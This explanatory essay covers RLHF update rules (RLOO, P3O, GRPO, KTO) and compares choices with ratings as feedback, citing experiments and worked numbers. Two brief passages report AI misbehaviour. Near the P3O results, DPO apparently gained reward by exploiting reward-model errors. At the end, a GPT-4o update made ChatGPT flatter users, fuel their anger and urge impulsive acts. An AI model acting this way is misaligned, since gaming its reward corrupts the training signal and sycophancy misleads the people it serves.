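½ [(r₁ − r₂) s(y₁) + (r₂ − r₁) s(y₂)] = ½ (r₁ − r₂) (s(y₁) − s(y₂))

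This is the same as the update from a choice, but with r₁ − r₂ in place of o − ½. The rejected output's reward is the baseline for the chosen output, and vice versa.

Larger groups work the same way. An output's reward minus the average reward of the others is the average of the differences between its reward and each of theirs. Zhou and colleagues use this to prove that the RLOO gradient for a group of any size equals the average of ½ (r_i − r_j) (s(y_i) − s(y_j)) over all pairs in the group.

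Some methods include an output's own reward in the average used as its baseline. The baseline then depends on the output, and with G outputs the average update is multiplied by (G − 1)/G, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. With two outputs, this halves the average update, which a developer can undo by doubling the step size.

In the star-rating example, RLOO with two outputs has a variance of 0.054. Averaging two updates that use the exact average reward as the baseline would give 0.029, so estimating the baseline from only one other output nearly doubles the variance. ReMax, which also generates two outputs but trains on only one of them, has a variance of 0.10.

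The Bradley-Terry model lets us compare RLOO with choices directly. If the reward gap between two outputs is Δ, the average of o − ½ is σ(Δ) − ½, which is close to Δ/4 when Δ is small. The average update from a choice is then about a quarter of the RLOO update. The fraction shrinks as the gap grows, because the average of o − ½ can never exceed ½. It is 0.025 at a gap of 0.1, 0.23 at a gap of 1, and 0.45 at a gap of 3, where a quarter of the gap would be 0.75. An RLOO update for a gap of 10 is a hundred times as large as one for a gap of 0.1, while the average choice update is only twenty times as large. Choices therefore limit the effect of a few extreme rewards, but they also make it harder to tell a good summary from an outstanding one.

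Individual clicks are also much noisier than exact rewards, because each click contributes +½ or −½ however small the gap. With a gap of 0.1, it takes about 400 clicks on the same pair for the average to be as large as its standard error, compared with about four for a gap of 1.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, with models of about seven billion parameters and rewards from a reward model. They compared it with RAFT, which also samples several outputs but trains only on the one with the highest reward. With two outputs, RAFT is a chosen-only method. They also included direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on stored pairs of chosen and rejected outputs. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries and answers from the datasets, and the table gives win rates in percent:

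| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four outputs | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two outputs | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, four outputs | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, two outputs | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a running mean | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value function | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
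| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

With two outputs, RLOO beat RAFT on all three tasks, by 2 to 10 points. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance also dropped more than RLOO's. These results fit the control-variate account, but they aren't a clean test of it, because the two methods differ in more than whether they use the rejected output. RAFT gives every winner the same weight, whereas RLOO's weight grows with the reward gap.

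PPO's value function did no better than the running mean, although PPO also differs in treating each token as a separate decision. PPO's results are probably due partly to poor tuning. On the Llama dialogue task, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO. Doubling the number of sampled outputs from two to four raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%.

### P3O and outputs from an older policy

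Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization, or P3O, the method of Wu and colleagues, arrives at the two-output formula from the other direction. They start from the ordinary policy gradient,

Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

and subtract the policy's average reward as a baseline. That average is itself a sum over outputs, Σ π(y₂) r(y₂), so they write it out:

Σ π(y₂) (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ∇π(y₁)

with the sum now running over all pairs. A second sample takes the place of the value function. Exchanging the two outputs and averaging then gives the same formula as RLOO.

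P3O goes beyond RLOO in how it handles outputs from an older policy. Generating text is slow, so developers often sample a large batch and take several steps on it. By the later steps, the outputs come from an older policy π_old and no longer have the right frequencies. The usual remedy is to multiply an output's contribution by its importance ratio,

ρ(y) = π(y) / π_old(y)

which gives more weight to outputs that the current policy would produce more often. Both outputs in P3O stand for draws from the current policy, so the update includes both ratios:

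½ ρ(y₁) ρ(y₂) (r₁ − r₂) (s(y₁) − s(y₂))

If the probabilities in the three-summary example have moved from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 40% and 20%, the ratio is 0.8 for A and 1.33 for B. A pair of A and B then gets a weight of 1.07, the product of the two ratios. The weight is much less stable for long outputs. If each of 200 tokens has become 1% more probable, the ratio for the whole output is 7.3, and if that holds for both outputs, the weight is about 53.

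With numerical rewards, a developer could avoid the product. A baseline doesn't have to come from the current policy, so

½ (r₁ − r₂) (ρ(y₁) s(y₁) − ρ(y₂) s(y₂))

has the same average and needs only one ratio per term. With choices, the two versions have different objectives. If each term has only its own ratio, training increases the win rate against the older policy that supplied the rivals. If each has both, training increases the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy.

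The ratios also change which baseline is best. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that with a ratio w on each output, the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient is the average of R·w² divided by the average of w². Suppose half of the outputs are right and get a reward of 1, the other half get 0, and training has raised the ratio to 1.2 for right outputs and lowered it to 0.8 for wrong ones. The average reward in the sample is 0.5, but the best baseline is 0.69. Li and colleagues estimate this correction to the baseline from the outputs in each group and find that it reduces the variance of the gradient by 25% to 35%.

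PPO uses clipping because ratios can become large. It stops raising a good output once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and stops lowering a bad one once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of this for pairs. One clips each output's ratio separately. The other clips the pair jointly, stopping once training has moved log π(y₁) − log π(y₂) by more than ε in the direction the rewards favour. Joint clipping gave the better trade-off between reward and drift from the starting model, although separate clipping reached a slightly higher reward on summaries. Clipping may matter little when the policy changes slowly. In PPO runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

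Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change P3O's updates, because the constant cancels in r₁ − r₂. In PPO, the value function has to learn the constant first, so two reward models that predict identical choices can produce different training runs. RLOO's updates are also unaffected by the constant, and so are updates from choices, because a choice doesn't include one.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summaries and dialogue, with policies of one and six billion parameters. They compared it with PPO and with a version of DPO that trains on fresh outputs. On summaries, DPO moved 25% further from the starting model than P3O did at the same reward. On dialogue, GPT-4 chose P3O's answers over PPO's 57.0% of the time and over the starting model's 69.3%. DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O when the reward model scored them, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 did. This suggests that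 some of DPO's reward came from exploiting the reward model's errors.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O with a reward model that they had already fitted to choices, not with raw clicks. The difference between the model's scores for the two outputs sets the weight of each update, so the weight has none of the randomness of a single click. The experiments support the pairwise form of the update, but they don't show how well it would work with only one click per pair.

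### GRPO with a group of two

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and it became a standard method for training models to reason. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

With two outputs, the mean lies halfway between the two rewards, so the better output is half a gap above it and the worse one half a gap below. The standard deviation is also half the gap. The division therefore gives +1 and −1 whatever the gap was. Rewards of 9 and 1 lead to the same update as rewards of 5.01 and 5.00,

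½ (s(y_w) − s(y_l))

which is twice the update from a choice. If the rewards are equal, there is no update. (Software that divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives ±0.71 instead, which again doesn't depend on the gap.)

GRPO with two outputs thus reduces a reward model's scores to one bit per pair, but near ties affect training differently than they do with human choices. When two summaries are almost equally good, people pick each about half the time, so the updates nearly cancel. A reward model that scores one summary 0.01 higher does so every time, even if the difference is an error, and each repetition pushes the policy toward that summary as strongly as a large difference would.

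This problem doesn't arise when a program marks each answer right or wrong, as in most work on reasoning. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) show in *It Takes Two* that, apart from clipping, GRPO's update is the average gradient of the right answers minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. That standard deviation is 0.5 for a group of sixteen with eight right answers, 0.24 if only one is right, and zero if all are right or all are wrong. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result and notes that the DPO gradient is built from the same differences, with other positive weights.

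Wu, Ma and colleagues argue from this that groups work because they supply contrasts, and that an accurate estimate of the average reward matters less. This is partly a difference of wording, since under the identity from Zhou and colleagues, subtracting the average reward of the other answers is the same as averaging over pairs. Wu, Ma and colleagues also describe the wrong answer as a control variate, but their proof requires the gradients of right and wrong answers to be positively correlated, and those of independent answers to a single prompt are not. The coin-flip argument doesn't need this correlation because its control variate is the sum of both gradients.

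Their experiments compared groups of two with groups of sixteen. They trained three models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 7,500 mathematics problems at a time, and tested them on five benchmarks. Training with groups of two used an eighth of the outputs and 21% of the time, and reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen. That percentage includes what the models could do before training. The improvement in average accuracy was about 94% as large as with groups of sixteen.

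The difference between group sizes also varied between tests. After training on one set of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with groups of two and 75.9% with groups of sixteen. After training on another set, it scored 64.8% with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of sixteen on problems from the AMC competition. Wu, Ma and colleagues used eight times as many prompts per batch and a learning rate eight times as high for the groups of two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

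Small groups often contain no contrast between right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 81% of groups of sixteen. The difference is small for the same amount of generation, though, since eight separate pairs have an 80% chance of including at least one mixed pair. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues against any fixed group size, because a fixed size wastes outputs on easy problems and can still produce no right answer on hard ones. Wu, Ma and colleagues found that groups of two did better than groups of sixteen, in less time, when they replaced groups that had no contrast with new samples.

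*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the groups that remain after those whose answers all got the same reward are dropped. In a pair with one right and one wrong answer, the mean reward is always ½. If the model solves the problem 10% of the time, a right answer should get credit of 0.9, but in a pair it gets only 0.5. For the same reason, wrong answers to easy problems get too small a penalty. Near a success rate of ½, this error is about eighteen times larger for pairs than for groups of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error.

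Yang and colleagues improved results by reweighting updates according to each problem's difficulty. But they also state that the errors in the credit given to individual pairs cancel in the average update if it includes the groups without a contrast as zeros.

Gong and colleagues object to groups of two more directly. With B prompts and G outputs to each, the mean squared error of the RLOO gradient is

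c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

c₁ measures how much the gradient differs from prompt to prompt, c₂ is the noise that would remain if the baseline were the exact average reward, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating that average. If the total number of outputs BG is fixed, larger groups reduce the last term but leave room for fewer prompts. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Since the size has to be a whole number, two is best only if c₃ is less than twice c₁.

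Gong and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on ten benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 40.8% with groups of 4 outputs, 43.7% with 8, 44.2% with 16, 41.4% with 32 and 44.5% with 64. Adjusting the group size during training gave 45.1%. The dip at 32 suggests that chance accounts for some of these differences, but the smallest groups did worst. Their formula assumes that generating outputs is the main cost. When people make the comparisons, their time usually costs more, which favours small groups.

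### Choosing the rival

So far the rival output has mostly been a fresh sample from the current policy. Both outputs can then contribute to the update, and the average win rate stays at ½, where a single choice is most informative. If two summaries differ in reward by 0.1, their win rates against a rival of about the same quality differ by 2.5 percentage points.

The developer can generate fewer outputs by reusing those from an older policy as rivals. The objective is then the win rate against that older policy, and the new output needs no importance ratio. Training on the rival as well requires an importance ratio for the rival, because s(y) no longer averages to zero over the older policy's outputs. These ratios vary more as the current policy moves away from the older one, and at some point it is better to use the old output only for comparison.

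The rival can also be a fixed reference answer, such as a summary by a human writer. The rejected-output argument fails completely here, because the reference answer is the same text every time and its log-probability gradient doesn't average to zero. Suppose the policy wins 70% of its comparisons with the reference and the developer still trains on ¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)). The policy's own outputs then contribute half of the correct gradient, and the reference term adds −0.1 × s(y_ref) on average. Training therefore makes the human summary less likely, even if all the policy's outputs are equally good. The developer should train only on the policy's own output.

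Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fixed reference becomes less informative as the policy improves, because a small change in reward changes the win rate in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current win rate. When the policy beats the reference 95% of the time, a difference of 0.1 in reward changes the win rate by only about half a percentage point. Detecting that difference in reward takes about five times as many choices as it would at a win rate of 50%, and about 25 times as many when the win rate is 99%.

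Those figures assume that the baseline rises with the win rate. If the developer keeps subtracting ½, the updates stay as large but carry less signal, and training at a win rate of 95% takes about 28 times as many choices. The same problem arises when the policy almost never beats a reference answer.

The last option is to take rivals from a group of fresh samples. Comparing every pair in a large group takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead uses tournaments between pairs to train models on long, open-ended writing. After one pass through the data, the model trained with three tournament rounds scored 52.3 overall, against 46.3 for comparing all pairs. After a second pass, four rounds reached 55.0, against a best all-pairs score of 50.6.

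## Ratings in place of choices

A developer who collects ratings doesn't need a rival. The policy produces one output y, a person gives it a rating r, and the update is

(r − b) s(y)

where b is the baseline. A rating of 3 is good news if the policy usually gets 2 and bad news if it usually gets 4, so the baseline does the job that the rejected output does in a choice.

### Five stars without a baseline

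Ratings from 1 to 5 are all positive, so without a baseline, training makes every rated output more likely. It reinforces a one-star summary a fifth as strongly as a five-star one. The average update is still correct, because making one output more likely makes the others less likely. But individual updates can make large changes to the policy that the ratings don't justify.

Suppose a policy produces summaries A and B half the time each, and every rater gives both four stars. With a step size of 0.25, sampling A raises its probability from 50% to 62%. The policy is now more likely to sample A again, which would raise the probability to 71%, while sampling B would lower it to 47%. These moves balance on average, so the probability drifts randomly. The moves also shrink when one summary dominates, so the policy can spend a long time producing almost nothing but A, although raters scored the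 two equally. Subtracting a baseline of 4 from each rating would have kept the probability at 50%.

In the 2017 translation experiments by Kreutzer and colleagues, the rating was a similarity score between 0 and 1. Without a baseline, the model took a small step towards even a poor translation. Subtracting the running mean as a baseline gave any translation that scored below the mean a negative value, so the model stepped away from it.

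Renumbering the stars from −2 to 2 subtracts a baseline of 3. That works if ratings average about 3, but if users give 4.5 stars on average, nearly all the weights are still positive. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, a thumbs-down causes no update. Counting them as +1 and −1 instead is the same as subtracting a baseline of ½ and doubling the step size.

The missing baseline is more harmful when the developer trains on a stored file of rated outputs, because the average of s(y) over the file is usually not zero. If a sufficiently flexible policy trains on the file until it converges, each output's probability becomes proportional to its rating times the number of copies in the file. A one-star answer that appears five times is then as likely as a five-star answer that appears once.

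### Harsh raters, generous raters and people who don't rate

People use the same scale differently. Suppose a harsh rater gives a good summary 3 stars and a poor one 2, while a generous rater gives them 5 and 4. The average of the four ratings is 3.5. Subtracting that baseline gives the good summary a weight of −0.5 from the harsh rater and +1.5 from the generous one, and the poor summary −1.5 and +0.5. The average weights, +0.5 for the good summary and −0.5 for the poor one, correctly favor the good summary, but four-fifths of the variance in the weights comes from the difference between the raters. If the same two people had chosen between the summaries, both would have picked the good one.

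This offset cancels on average as long as the choice of rater doesn't depend on the output. For example, a strict lawyer can rate all the answers to legal questions, because the strictness affects every answer to a given prompt equally.

Differences in how widely raters spread their scores don't cancel out. If one person gives a good summary 5 stars and a poor one 1, and another gives them 4 and 3, the first person has four times as much influence on the policy. When the two disagree about which summary is better, the first person's preference prevails. If they choose between the summaries instead, their judgments count equally.

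The usual correction is to standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This requires enough ratings per person to estimate both numbers, and it assumes that the raters saw outputs of similar quality. It also treats a wide spread of ratings as a habit of using the scale, when the person may care more about the differences between outputs.

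Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, measured how much coarse, noisy or skewed ratings reduce the benefit of training. They trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English models on simulated ratings with and without these flaws. They based the noise on 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had each scored out of 100. One worker could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average score of 50. Noise at that level reduced the improvement from training by about 30%.

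Coarse ratings did less harm. Rounding the scores to six levels didn't reduce the improvement, and the models still improved with only two levels. With most of the harsh and generous raters that Nguyen and colleagues simulated, the models kept at least 90% of the improvement. The harshest rater, who turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, reduced it by up to 35%. The models had a learned baseline, which can offset a rater's average harshness, so a model without one would probably have improved less. The simulation drew new noise for every rating, so it didn't include people who consistently overrate one kind of output, such as long outputs.

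Letting people decide whether to rate causes a further problem. An unrated output produces no update, so the policy learns from the rating multiplied by the chance that somebody gives one. Suppose one kind of answer makes half of its readers angry enough to leave one star, while another gets five stars from the 5% of readers who bother. Without a baseline, the first averages a reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per showing and the second 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so training favours the answer that makes people angry. A baseline of 3 changes the averages to −1 and +0.1, which puts the answers in the right order. But the baseline now affects what the policy learns, not only the noise in its updates, so the developer has to choose it carefully. People can skip choices too, but a skipped choice affects both outputs equally.

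### How much a judgement is worth

A choice between two outputs gives at most one bit of information. Rating one output on a five-point scale gives at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so rating both could give up to 4.6 bits.

Real ratings carry less than the 2.3 bits possible with five levels, because people don't use the levels equally often. If half of all ratings are 5, 30% are 4, 10% are 3 and the other two levels get 5% each, a rating carries 1.8 bits. Some of that information reflects the rater's mood or the difficulty of the prompt rather than the quality of the output.

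Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that ratings are not necessarily as informative as choices, even though anyone can turn two ratings into a choice by checking which is higher. People don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so a direct comparison can contain errors of a different kind and size. Shah and colleagues tested this on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk with seven tasks. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to estimate a number for every item or to say which item in a pair had the larger number. The table gives the revised results from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer treatment of the same experiments. For the workers who gave scores, the table shows the errors that remain after turning each worker's scores into choices.

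| Task | Errors, choosing | Errors, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
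| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. Choosing was more accurate or more consistent than rating in six of the seven tasks. The exception was the tagline task, where the difference was small. That task is the closest to judging a model's writing.

The times favour choices less than they appear to. Both groups saw the same items, but the choosers saw them in pairs. If each item appeared in only one pair, the choosers gave half as many answers, so each choice took about as long as a score. That is still fast, since each choice required looking at two items.

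Whether the lower error makes up for the lost detail depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is, relative to the range of qualities. Shah and colleagues prove that with d items and n judgements, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks in proportion to d/n for both formats, so collecting more judgements doesn't change which format is better. They can't determine the exact noise levels at which one format becomes better than the other, because their bounds are too loose, and they recommend testing both formats on a few items with known answers.

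When two outputs are nearly equal in quality and errors are normally distributed, a choice with the same noise as the difference between two ratings contains 2/π, or about 64%, as much information about the quality gap. A choice is therefore more informative than two ratings by the same person if the variance of its noise is less than 64% of the variance of the noise in their difference. A rough conversion of the error rates above gives a ratio of 38% for circles, 43% for piano notes, 64% for spelling mistakes and 78% for distances. Choices should thus be more informative than ratings for circles and piano notes, equally informative for spelling mistakes and less informative for distances.

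*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives results for these three tasks, using the answers of five workers at a time. On piano notes, the average squared error was 0.444 with choices and 0.508 with scores. On spelling, it was 0.358 with choices and 0.350 with scores. Both results fit the calculation. On distances, however, the error with choices was about half the error with scores, 0.168 against 0.330. This is probably because the calculation concerns two ratings by one person, whose offset cancels when we subtract them. The five workers' estimates of distances were pooled, so a worker who thinks that all American cities are far apart would distort the result.

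The same calculation applies to policy updates. Suppose each rater has a fixed offset with variance τ², each judgement adds fresh noise with variance ω², and people choose by silently rating both outputs and picking the higher one. Suppose also that the baseline equals the exact average rating and that the outputs are of nearly equal quality. If there are no offsets, two ratings are as useful as about three (π) choices. One choice is more useful than two ratings only if τ² is more than about 2.1 (π − 1) times ω². Choices therefore help most when a developer has many raters with different standards and too few ratings from each to standardise their scores. If people are more accurate when they compare outputs directly, as most of the Mechanical Turk tasks suggest, choices become worthwhile at smaller offsets.

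### Simulated translation experiments

Machine translation provides the most direct comparisons between updates from ratings and updates from choices. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) trained a feature-based French-to-English model with simulated users. The model started at 0.265 BLEU on news commentary. Ratings raised this to 0.267 after 370,000 iterations, and binary choices raised it to 0.273 after 115,000. When the task was instead to mark noun phrases in sentences, ratings scored higher than choices, at 0.923 against 0.914.

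Sokolov and colleagues attribute the faster training with choices to less noisy gradients. On translation, the gradients' variance was about eight times smaller with binary choices than with ratings. But their rating method had no baseline. Its loss was one minus a sentence's BLEU score. Most sentences score much closer to 0 than to 1, so the loss consisted largely of a constant that a baseline would have removed.

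Kreutzer and colleagues added the baseline in 2017, using neural networks. They first trained a model on proceedings of the European Parliament and then adapted it to news commentary and to TED talks. A program rated each translation by comparing it with a human translation that the model never saw. The table shows the largest gain in BLEU for each kind of feedback, now on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Feedback | News | TED talks |
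|---|---|---|
| Ratings, no baseline | 2.89 | 5.18 |
| Binary choices | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| Ratings, running-mean baseline | 4.08 | 5.89 |

The more reliable finding here is that the baseline helps, because the two rating methods differ in little else. For models that split rare words into pieces, using the running mean as a baseline added 1.2 points on news and 1.7 on TED talks.

The choice method differed from the rating methods in several ways at once. One difference was the second translation, in which one word, at a random position, came from a reversed version of the model's ranking. A word near the bottom of a ranking of 30,000 words is usually nonsense in context. Many of the simulated choices were therefore probably between an ordinary translation and one with an absurd word, and a trained model already avoids such words. Two independent samples would have differed in more useful ways.

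The choice method also made much smaller changes to the model. Kreutzer and colleagues tuned the step size on held-out data and chose 10⁻⁵ for ratings, 10⁻⁶ for choices on news and 10⁻⁷ for choices on TED talks. They also kept the version of each model that did best on held-out data. For choices, the best run on each set reached that version after 14,000 iterations, compared with 543,000 for ratings on news and 1.1 million for ratings on TED talks. Multiplying step size by iterations gives a rough limit on how far the parameters could move, which was about 390 times higher for ratings than for choices on news and about 8,000 times higher on TED talks. The model trained on choices had hardly improved on TED talks when its run peaked, although Kreutzer and colleagues count the short runs as an advantage in speed.

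Another result suggests that the single bit wasn't the main problem. Kreutzer and colleagues also ran the choice method with the exact difference between the two scores in place of the bit. The gains were 1.79 on news and 0.26 on TED talks, almost the same as with binary choices. If the loss of detail had limited the gains, restoring it should have increased them.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the choice method should check the sign in the 2017 formula for binary feedback, which contradicts the paper's own definition of the loss. Training minimises this loss, which Kreutzer and colleagues define for a pair of translations as how much worse the first is than the second. Their formula, however, gives a loss of 1 when the second translation has the larger individual loss, which means that the first is better. Taken literally, it would train the model to avoid its better translations. The same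 formula appears in the copy of the paper on their university's website and in the accompanying poster, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Seq2Seq Learning*, by Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler. The formula in the 2016 paper matches the definition, with a loss of 1 when the first translation is worse. The 2017 formula would also be correct if its symbol for the loss of a single translation stood for quality instead. The mistake is probably only in the notation, since a model that learned from reversed choices is unlikely to have gained 1.72 points.

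### Human raters and choosers

A year later the same group replaced the simulated users with people. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen of them rated 800 translations on a five-point scale. Fourteen others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, choosing the better one or declaring no preference. They repeated a quarter of the material to test whether each person would judge it the same way twice.

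Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Agreement | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Same person, second time | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Between the most consistent people | – | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Between people, most disputed items removed | – | 0.324 | 0.352 |

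Raters agreed with each other about as much as choosers did, and neither group agreed very well. Standardising the ratings improved agreement, as we would expect if some raters score higher overall or use a wider range of scores than others. Choices have no equivalent correction. Agreement was still low after standardising, so these differences can't explain most of the disagreement.

The choosers were more consistent with themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). With so few people, this result is weak evidence either way. If the true difference is as large as the one observed, a study would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

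The comparison also gave the choosers an advantage they wouldn't have in training. Each pair contained one translation from a general model and one from a model adapted to TED talks, and Kreutzer and colleagues kept the pairs whose automatic quality scores differed most. Two samples from one policy are usually more alike, and the choosers said that similar translations, or two similarly bad ones, were the hardest to judge. Raters had trouble weighing different types of error against each other and judging long sentences with few but serious mistakes. On a scale where 10 means very easy, choosers gave their task an average of 5.7 and raters gave theirs 4.8.

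Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised agreement to 0.506, while keeping only the five most self-consistent choosers raised it to 0.391. Removing the most disputed translations had the larger effect on choices. So a developer who collects ratings may gain more from finding careful raters, while one who collects choices may gain more from avoiding pairs too similar in quality to judge.

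Kreutzer and colleagues then trained translation models on the judgements. They fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the choices, then trained a policy on the predictions of each. The translation model started at 27.0 BLEU. It reached 28.1 with the reward model fitted to ratings and 27.8 with the one fitted to choices, a statistically significant difference. The predictions of the rating-based reward model also correlated more strongly with an automatic error measure (−0.22 against −0.13).

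This small advantage for ratings may have little to do with people. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human judgements with simulated ones, the results were 28.2 for ratings and 27.8 for choices, which is nearly the same gap. The way they simulated choices offers a partial explanation. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the BLEU scores of the two translations, each between 0 and 1, into a probability. Since the scores can't differ by more than 1, even a perfect translation beats a worthless one only 73% of the time, and most pairs come out close to 50%. The rating-based estimator also learned from 800 rated translations, while the choice-based one had 400 pairs. Both estimators drew about four-fifths of their training batches from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, rather than from human judgements.

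Because both arms used an estimator, the experiment doesn't compare the rating update with the choice update either. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one model directly on the stored ratings, which reached 27.5, but they didn't train one directly on choices. For a clean comparison, an experimenter would draw two fresh outputs from one policy, ask the same people to rate both and, on another day, to choose between them, and then train separately with the rating update, (r − b) s(y), and the choice update, ¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)).

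Kreutzer and colleagues studied reliability because an earlier project with an online shop had failed. They had tried to train a translation model on 148,000 ratings, on a five-star scale, that users had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable, because similar methods had succeeded with simulated feedback on the same kind of text. The later study got a better result from only 800 translations, probably because paid students who knew both languages rated more carefully than shoppers did.

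### Asking which preference is stronger

Ratings show how much better one output is than another, which a single choice between them cannot. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, try to recover this information from comparisons alone. They point out that two annotators who agree on the better output may still give it inconsistent scores. In their method, the annotator looks at two completed choices, say A over B and C over D, and indicates which preference is stronger. If it is the first, then

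r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

Training then pushes the gap between A and B above the current gap between C and D. It treats the second gap as a constant because the model could otherwise satisfy the inequality by reversing its preference for C over D.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this with DPO on a dataset in which several language models had scored the outputs. They used the scores to work out which preferences were stronger, then discarded the scores. With a three-billion-parameter model, the best version was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest alternative at predicting which output in an unseen pair was better. It also beat a version of DPO that used the actual score differences, though errors in the scores may have limited the benefit of using them.

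Chittepu and colleagues found a trade-off between accurate predictions and good text. The version with the most accurate predictions compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones. Drawing pairs of preferences at random made stronger preferences appear more often, which lowered accuracy but produced better text. When a language model labelled random pairs directly, without scores, the text improved but the predictions did not become more accurate.

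These results show that comparisons can carry information about the strength of a preference, but the judges were models rather than people. The method would be demanding for a person, because each extra bit concerns four outputs and often two unrelated prompts. An annotator might have to decide whether the difference in quality between two summaries is larger than the difference between two poems.

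### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the easiest to collect, because users can give them while they use a product. They usually arrive one at a time, for outputs from whichever version of the model was running that day. The plain rating update assumes that outputs come from the current version, so developers need a different method to train on a stored log of these ratings.

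Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known one. For each output it computes how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the reference model:

h(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

It then compares h(y) with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training raises σ(β(h(y) − z)) for outputs with a thumbs-up and σ(β(z − h(y))) for outputs with a thumbs-down, where β controls how fast the effect levels off. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

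Differentiating shows how close this is to the rating update. While z stays fixed, an output with a thumbs-up gets the update

β · p(1 − p) · s(y), with p = σ(β(h(y) − z))

and an output with a thumbs-down gets the same with a minus sign. At the start of training, h(y) and z are both zero, so the weights are +β/4 and −β/4. Apart from the step size, this is the plain update with thumbs counted as +1 and −1. The difference comes later. Once training has raised an output so far that β(h(y) − z) is 3, its weight has fallen from 0.25β to 0.045β, and the weight of a thumbs-down fades in the same way once the output has become rare. The plain update would keep pushing at full strength each time it came across the output in the log.

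KTO doesn't need outputs to be paired, so a developer can use every thumbs-up and thumbs-down in the log. Separate multipliers for the two kinds of rating can make up for a log in which nine out of ten ratings are thumbs-up. But neither the multipliers nor the reference point can correct for why people give a thumbs-up.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

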